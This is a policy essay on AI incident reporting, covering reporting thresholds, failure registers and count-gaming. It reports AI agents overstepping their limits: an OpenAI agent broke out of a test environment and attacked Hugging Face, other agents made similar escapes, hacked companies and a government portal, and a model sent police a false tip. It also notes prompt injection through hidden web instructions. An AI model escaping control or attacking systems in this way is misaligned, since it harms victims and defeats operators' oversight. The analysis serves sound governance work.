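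The day after the charter, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent compromises the limits its operator has set by taking significant actions nobody instructed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These definitions are much better suited to finding persistent failures than a threshold of death or injury.

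The reporting rules also leave gaps. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. Failures that attackers provoke are among the most likely to be slow to fix, and companies that follow the definition will have to record them elsewhere. Each company is also supposed to set its own severity scores, because the agencies leave common ones to future work. Two companies could therefore report different numbers of serious incidents for the same behaviour. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also lists sharing incident information among the agency's future tasks.

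The model filed one of the visa applications in May and 19 in August. These could count as one incident, two or 20, because the practices' definition refers only to "an occurrence". Comparing the failure rates in the two months also requires the number of test runs. The rate rose nineteenfold if Anthropic ran the test equally often in both months, but didn't change if it ran the test once in May and 19 times in August.

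### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of the year, but it fell below California's reporting threshold, according to state officials cited in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

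This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53. Two of its four conditions require death or injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth would have required the agent to deceive OpenAI itself in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably fall below their thresholds too.

OpenAI notified the EU, although it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can count as serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta add that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both OpenAI and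 Anthropic.

OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate, so the public knows a good deal about this one breach but far less about how often agents break out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed similar escapes, and many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands may have happened over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). That range is a guess, but it is the best available estimate of the total.

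Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the state laws' definition, so California's official count of breakouts for that summer could be zero. The count would be zero again next year whether developers prevented nine tenths of breakouts or breakouts tripled without injuring anyone.

Voluntary disclosure fills part of this gap, but often late. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so after a newspaper asked. Anthropic didn't notice until late September that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Counting these events by disclosure date would move some of the summer's failures into the autumn.

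### Why a severe-harm threshold gives no trend

The breach was a dramatic event with an identifiable victim. A moderate failure in everyday use is even less likely to meet such a threshold, however often it occurs. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice 20,000 times a year. In 100 of these cases someone needs medical treatment, and in two someone dies or suffers serious harm. The company then introduces a fix meant to halve the problem, and a regulator wants to know whether it worked.

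As the earlier calculation for rare failures showed, an 80% chance of detecting a halving takes about 49 incidents before the repair and an equally long period after it. How long that takes depends on what companies must report:

| Events that companies must report | Reports per year before the repair | Time needed before and again after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous reply | 20,000 | 1 day |
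| Someone needs medical treatment | 100 | 6 months |
| Death or serious harm to health | 2 | 25 years |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one event | 0 | No period is long enough |

Every row assumes constant use and complete reporting, which is optimistic. No chatbot stays the same for 25 years, so under the third rule the regulator will never find out. Even if the repair does nothing, about one year in seven will pass without a death or serious harm, and the company could then truthfully announce a year without a reportable incident.

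The number of severe cases can also follow a different trend from the failure that causes them. If the company adds an emergency number to every medical answer, deaths may stop because people get help in time, even though the chatbot gives as much dangerous advice as before. The regulator would see reports fall from two to none. Users would be safer, but the drop would not be evidence that the advice had improved.

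Even with a lower reporting threshold, a regulator that lacks data on how much a system is used can't tell whether a change in reported incidents comes from a change in the failure rate or a change in use.

### The case for a high threshold

The strongest practical reason to set a high threshold is the work that reports create. If an official spent half an hour on each of those 20,000 replies, one kind of failure at one company would occupy five or six people full time. In GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute describes the US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, as "deluged with information that's not helpful to them". Hogsett speaks for banks, which would like to file fewer reports, but NHTSA also raised its threshold to filter out minor crashes.

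A high reporting threshold suits an authority whose job is to respond to emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, emphasises "timely notification of actionable information" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). An emergency official can do little with the thousandth report of a known failure, but for someone measuring a trend it is as useful as the first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists evaluating safety measures and pricing insurance among the uses of incident data, and both require a fair number of ordinary cases.

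Much of the work comes from investigating every event individually. A company could instead report serious events one by one and the rest as totals. Twenty thousand dangerous replies would then be one line in a table, although the company would still have to find and classify them, or estimate their number from a sample. The crash order already sets a five-day deadline for the most serious crashes and a monthly deadline for the others.

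Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The fear of lawsuits that keeps companies from sharing their logs also applies to candid incident reports, which Hoefer points out prosecutors could use too. A precise account of how an agent got past its controls could also help attackers. If a lower reporting threshold leads to more such reports, companies may write them more cautiously or avoid looking for failures they would have to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

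Legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats may be weakening in the United States, where the 2015 law that provides it was due to expire in December 2026. In November the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. If the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility by reporting its own failures. A narrower rule could prevent the report from being used as evidence in court while still allowing victims to prove the same facts by other means. Incident counts also reveal less than accounts of individual cases, so confidentiality is a better reason to restrict access to detailed reports than to withhold counts.

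### What GovAI's proposals would add

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would widen what companies report to include near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. Under such rules, the Hugging Face breach would be much more likely to be reportable, as would many of the escapes that caused no damage. A regulator could then count escapes before one injured someone.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. This evidence matters because a regulator can only recognise a recurring failure if it knows what caused the earlier one. If the same agent enters three companies' systems and none of them can tell where it came from, the attacks will appear unrelated in the record.

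What an investigation can reveal depends heavily on its terms, as METR's shows. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of the summer's incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The EU doesn't require outside investigations or oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Investigations are also expensive, and a careful study of one breach can't show how often breaches happen. They work best alongside incident counts, because the counts show which failures keep recurring and investigators can find out why.

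The sixth recommendation is the safe harbour. The seventh is that developers should have to plan repairs, that someone should check whether they carry them out, and that other companies should learn from the results. This comes closest to what tracking a slow-to-fix failure requires. But checking whether a repair worked requires the failure's rate before and after, not just confirmation that the company made the change. None of the seven recommendations, as GovAI lists them, mentions exposure.

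CSET proposes a wider set of reporting channels, with mandatory reports for the most important incidents, voluntary reports for those outside the mandate, and an accessible form for the public. It also favours an independent investigation agency. Voluntary and public reports could capture failures that no legal definition anticipated, but they are less suitable for measuring trends because the chance that an incident gets reported changes over time.

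### Reporting beyond the frontier

Even an ideal rule for frontier developers would miss many persistent failures. Matias and Zhang criticise the RAISE Act for defining the models it covers by how much money and computing power went into training them. A small model that can move money or control a computer may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would base the duty to report on a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it.

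Matias and Zhang's second argument is that developers can't see every failure. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer never learns what it does there. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain. Under the EU's rules, Article 73 requires both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to report, while Article 55 applies only to the provider of the model.

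The person who sees the harm from a slow-to-fix failure often can't repair its cause. When a chatbot invents a court case, the law firm or the judge discovers it. When a clinic's AI assistant gives a wrong dose, the clinic may know about it without the model's developer finding out. If ten clinics using the same model each had one such case a year, none of them would see a pattern, but someone who received all ten reports, with the model's name and version, would.

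But the duty would then fall on many organisations with no safety staff, which would define and detect failures in different ways. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards for AI incidents exist yet, and that transparency will be unreliable without them. They want simpler and cheaper ways to report. A clinic could reasonably complete a short form about harm to a patient, but it couldn't work out why the model failed, so its report would be of little use unless the developer had to examine it.

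## How should a record of slow-to-fix failures be built?

No current law would produce a failure rate on its own, so anyone who wants to follow a persistent failure needs a separate register. It should be organized by category of failure, because a single incident has no trend. The company that runs the system is best placed to keep the register because it knows how often people use the system, but someone outside the company should be able to check the figures. Every quarter, the company should add a new entry for each category and leave the old entries unchanged.

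### One entry, filled in

At the end of its second year, the taxi company from the first example might record its school bus failures as follows. All names and numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry for October to December, year 2 |
|---|---|
| Category | Drives past a stopped school bus |
| Definition | Version 1: the car passes a bus whose stop arm is out, whether or not anyone is near |
| Exposure | Version 1: buses with the stop arm out that a car has to stop for, from the buses' own location records |
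| This quarter | 4 passings, 5,000 buses: 0.8 per thousand (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0) |
| Year 2 | 16 passings, 16,000 buses: 1.0 per thousand (0.6 to 1.6) |
| Year 1 | 10 passings, 5,000 buses: 2.0 per thousand (1.0 to 3.7) |
| Severity | Could kill a child. Nobody hurt so far; a child was close to the road in 5 of the 16 passings in year 2 |
| Half-life | 12 months (5 months to no decline). All incidents per mile: 6.5 months |
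| First fix, 1 January of year 2 | Better detection of flashing lights. Rate fell by 45% (78% fall to 41% rise) |
| Second fix, 1 October of year 2 | Car waits until the stop arm folds. Rate fell by 27% (83% fall to 142% rise) |
| Source of reports | Cameras on the buses, which catch about nine passings in ten according to audits in both years |
| Planned exposure | 32,000 buses in year 3 |
| Owner | Ines Falk, head of driving behaviour, who can hold back a software release |
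| Status | Open and escalated; next review at the end of March |

The company uses the buses' location records because its cars can't reliably count the buses they meet. A car that fails to recognise a bus may drive past it and leave it out of the count, which would make the failure rate look lower than it is.

The company has to keep enough evidence behind each number to tell one cause from another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. It distinguishes between problems in how developers built the agent, problems in its surroundings (such as a web page with hidden instructions) and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. If a category's rate stays flat after a fix, this evidence can show whether the fix failed or another cause became more common.

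Someone also has to assign new reports to the right category. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software that compares the text of a new report with known incidents and ranks the likely matches. The test used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and the rankings improved considerably when the software used the full description as well as the title. The software matches reports of the same event, but a register also has to group separate events that show the same failure. Two robotaxi stories may share most of their words but describe different faults, so a person should make the final decision.

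### When to open, escalate and close an entry

The company should set its decision rules before it sees the results. The thresholds below are a matter of judgement, and a chatbot company might choose others.

| Decision | Rule | School buses at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The category's rate is clearly falling more slowly than the overall rate, or the failure could kill or seriously injure someone and has returned after a fix | Opened because it could kill and has returned |
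| Escalate | Someone is seriously hurt, two fixes in a row show no clear effect, or planned growth could raise the yearly number of failures | Escalated because of the two fixes and the planned growth |
| Close | The upper limit on the rate is below a target set in advance, and the result has held through at least one later software release | Far from closing: the target is 0.1 per thousand |
| "Cannot be determined" | The data fit both a worthwhile improvement and none, or a change in exposure, detection or definitions has broken the series | Applies to the effect of each fix |

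Whether a category meets the first condition for opening an entry depends on the exposure measure. Per mile, bus passings were clearly declining more slowly than scrapes. Per stopped bus, they became 2.25 times as common relative to scrapes, but the interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.4, so the two may have improved at the same rate. Stopped buses are the better measure, but with it the category qualifies only because it is dangerous and has returned. A company that chose the measure after seeing both results could keep almost any borderline category out of the register.

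An escalated entry should go to someone who can limit exposure as well as order another patch. The 32,000 encounters planned for year 3 will bring about 16 passings, as in year 2, if the rate halves again, and 32 if it stays the same. The data can't rule out an unchanged rate, so a senior manager has to decide whether the fleet may grow before anyone knows that the fixes work.

A quarter without reports is not enough to close an entry. If the cars meet only 200 stopped buses over the summer, they have an 82% chance of passing none of them even at the year 2 rate. Reports also stop if the cameras fail. The rule of three, adjusted for failures that nobody records, gives the exposure needed without a single recorded failure:

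exposure needed = 3 / (target rate × inclusion probability)

For the buses this is 3 / (0.0001 × 0.9), or about 33,000 encounters, slightly more than the company plans for all of year 3. One recorded passing would raise the requirement to about 53,000. A chatbot company that relied on complaints, which reveal only about one failure in eight, would need about eight times as many conversations as one that caught every failure.

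Closing an entry means the failure has become rare enough, though it may still happen. A fleet that met 64,000 stopped buses a year would pass about six of them at exactly the target rate. The company therefore has to keep counting and reopen the entry if the rate rises clearly above the target again.

An entry marked "cannot be determined" should list what data are missing, who will collect them and by when. For the second fix, the owner might wait for more encounters or test the old and new software side by side. If the definition changed, the missing data might be a set of cases coded under both the old and new definitions. An entry that still has this verdict after a year should be escalated, since otherwise a company could avoid bad news by never collecting the data.

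### What existing proposals supply

The AI Incident Database can link repeated failures as *variants* of one incident. It introduced variants around the end of 2022, when its number of incidents had more than doubled within a year and a much steeper rise was expected. Atherton and McGregor's current guide defines a variant as a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident, with substantially similar causes and harms. Sixteen bus passings could therefore be recorded as one incident with fifteen variants, which preserves more information than recording them as a single episode. But slow-to-fix failures often outlast the system in which they first appeared, and it is unclear from the definition whether a new model version is still the same system. Editors may also record a repeat as a new incident when merging would hide something important, so the number of variants is not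 a reliable count of repeats.

The Agent Incident Registry is a good model for record-keeping. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates under written rules. They also mark missing facts as unknown. For 390 of the remaining 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and an analyst who took this to mean "no safeguard" would draw the wrong conclusion. The registry can't supply failure rates, because it covers public disclosures from many companies and has no figures on how much people use the agents.

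Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines that would provide much of the evidence needed to judge a fix. Companies would log every change to a model or its safeguards with a date, and recalibrate their alerts after major changes. Their reporting template requires the model version and lets reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. But its incident number only links the first report on an incident to later reports on the same incident, and the template has no field for exposure or for earlier incidents of the same kind.

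*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, collects the problems that experts raised at three workshops and in 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six areas, from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. Participants found it unclear what to monitor and what to do about an anomaly, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. The exposure measure, decision rules and intervals in a register address these complaints, but only for tracking slow-to-fix failures. The report lists gaps and covers incident monitoring only briefly, so a company could not build a register from it alone.

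*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, covers the institutions around a register but not the fields of the record. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and describe a reporting system along seven dimensions, including its goal, who reports to whom, whether the law requires reporting and what happens after a report. They found that few systems manage both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They also show why a register needs several sources. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

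### Gaming the numbers

Once a bonus or a licence depends on a failure rate, people can lower the rate without fixing anything, by recording fewer failures or counting more exposure.

In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (2015), a review of why safety stops improving in many industries, Dekker and Pitzer argue that holding people accountable for low incident counts encourages them to suppress bad news. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which fewer reported incidents were associated with a higher death rate (correlation −0.82). They also report that airline passengers face a higher risk of dying on carriers that report fewer incidents. Suppression could explain both results, since a workplace that discourages reports may also neglect dangers. Dekker and Pitzer also take the results as evidence that minor incidents and fatal accidents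 have different causes. Under either explanation, a falling number of reports is poor evidence of safety.

Companies can also exploit a definition. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. Consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches in states that closed the loophole.

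Inflated exposure is easier to overlook. In many American states, drivers on the far side of a divided road don't have to stop for a school bus. If the taxi company added 16,000 such encounters to its year 2 figures, its failure rate would halve. The exposure measure in the register therefore has a version number, like the definition of the failure. After any change, the company should recalculate the old rates or start a new series.

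The best protection against suppressed reports is an audit in which an outsider chooses cases at random from the raw logs. The company should also avoid tying the owner's pay to the count. It could instead judge the owner on whether audits find failures that the register missed, which gives the owner a reason not to ignore failures. Automated filters need checking too, and Sidhu and colleagues would not let a filter for repeated alerts hide any alert in the most severe categories. None of this helps if the company can edit the logs before the auditor sees them, so the logs should show any later changes.

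### Lawsuits and trade secrets

A record of slow-to-fix failures carries more legal risk than an ordinary incident log, because it shows that the company knew about a danger, tried two fixes and kept operating. McGregor cites a social media addiction case as an example of the lawsuits companies fear. A jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Wei and Heim note that companies may respond to legal risk by writing less down.

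McGregor recommends that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. This could get a fault repaired, but a requirement such as "wait until the stop arm folds" doesn't record how often the old fix failed. McGregor also argues that incident data are the best evidence for a company's claim that its products are getting safer. That is a good argument for recording all failures, but a weaker one for recording the few that aren't improving.

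In American aviation, pilots and other staff can instead report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied this model, also with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Legal protection is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part.

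Liability can also be useful. Wei and Heim cite research finding that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. It would be reasonable to require companies to give a regulator the counts, exposure and dates of fixes, and to let them send candid accounts of causes to a separate body that can't punish them. Plaintiffs could still obtain the counts, but since every company would have to produce them, none would gain by keeping no record.

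Usage figures are commercially sensitive, and a company can't protect them just by leaving exposure out of an entry that gives both a count and a rate. Anyone who reads that there were 16 passings at a rate of 1.0 per thousand can work out that the cars met 16,000 buses. The company could instead publish the rate as an index, with year 1 set to 100 and year 2 at 50, and show the real numbers to an auditor. This hides the size of the business, but competitors can still work out its growth if the counts are public. Exposure for a single category also reveals less than total use, because a competitor can learn little about a fleet's revenue from the number of stopped buses it meets.

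### Failures that nobody is looking for

A list of known failures can distract from unknown ones. Dekker and Pitzer write that a long run without recorded incidents can make people in an organisation feel invulnerable. Their example is the Macondo blowout, an explosion on an oil rig that killed 11 people after six years supposedly free of incidents and injuries. More paperwork would not necessarily have helped, since BP had warned two years earlier that it had too many risk processes to manage effectively.

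The objection is a good reason to keep the register short. If engineers have to update 200 entries a quarter, they will have little time to read anything else. The company should set aside part of its review budget for conversations or journeys chosen without regard to the existing categories, and record how many new kinds of failure reviewers find per thousand reviewed. If that number stays high while every listed category improves, the register is missing much of the problem. Reviewers who find nothing new should report how many cases they read, because finding nothing new in ten cases is much weaker evidence than finding nothing new in ten thousand.

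### Very safe systems

The French safety researcher René Amalberti, whose *The Demand for Safety and Its Paradoxes* (2013) examines the side effects of pursuing ever more safety, raises a deeper objection. He has argued that incident reporting loses its power to predict disasters once a system becomes extremely safe, with a risk of catastrophe below about one in ten million per operation. By then, people have dealt with the failures that regularly precede accidents. The remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of ordinary events that didn't look important in a report. More reporting and procedures then bring little improvement, and rigid procedures can leave people less able to cope with a surprise.

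Many AI failures are much more common than that. The fictional taxis pass one stopped bus in every thousand, and in Transluce's tests the newest chatbots reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations. At such rates, a register can still measure whether repairs work. It can also give some indication of the danger, because the failure can lead directly to harm. For example, a taxi that passes a bus while a child is crossing may hit the child.

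Incident reports may already be a poor guide to future deaths in driverless taxis. At the rate for American traffic that Kalra and Paddock used, a five-mile trip carries a risk of death of about one in 18 million. If driverless taxis are at least as safe, their fatal crashes are rare enough that Amalberti expects incident reports to predict little about them. A company could then close every entry in its register and still not know what will cause the next death.

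For accidents of this kind, how several small failures could combine matters more than a count of them. When a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, a count would show only one more passed bus. To prevent similar cases, engineers also need to know that the car's software was uncertain, that the worker could override its caution, and that no other safeguard protected the children if the worker was wrong.
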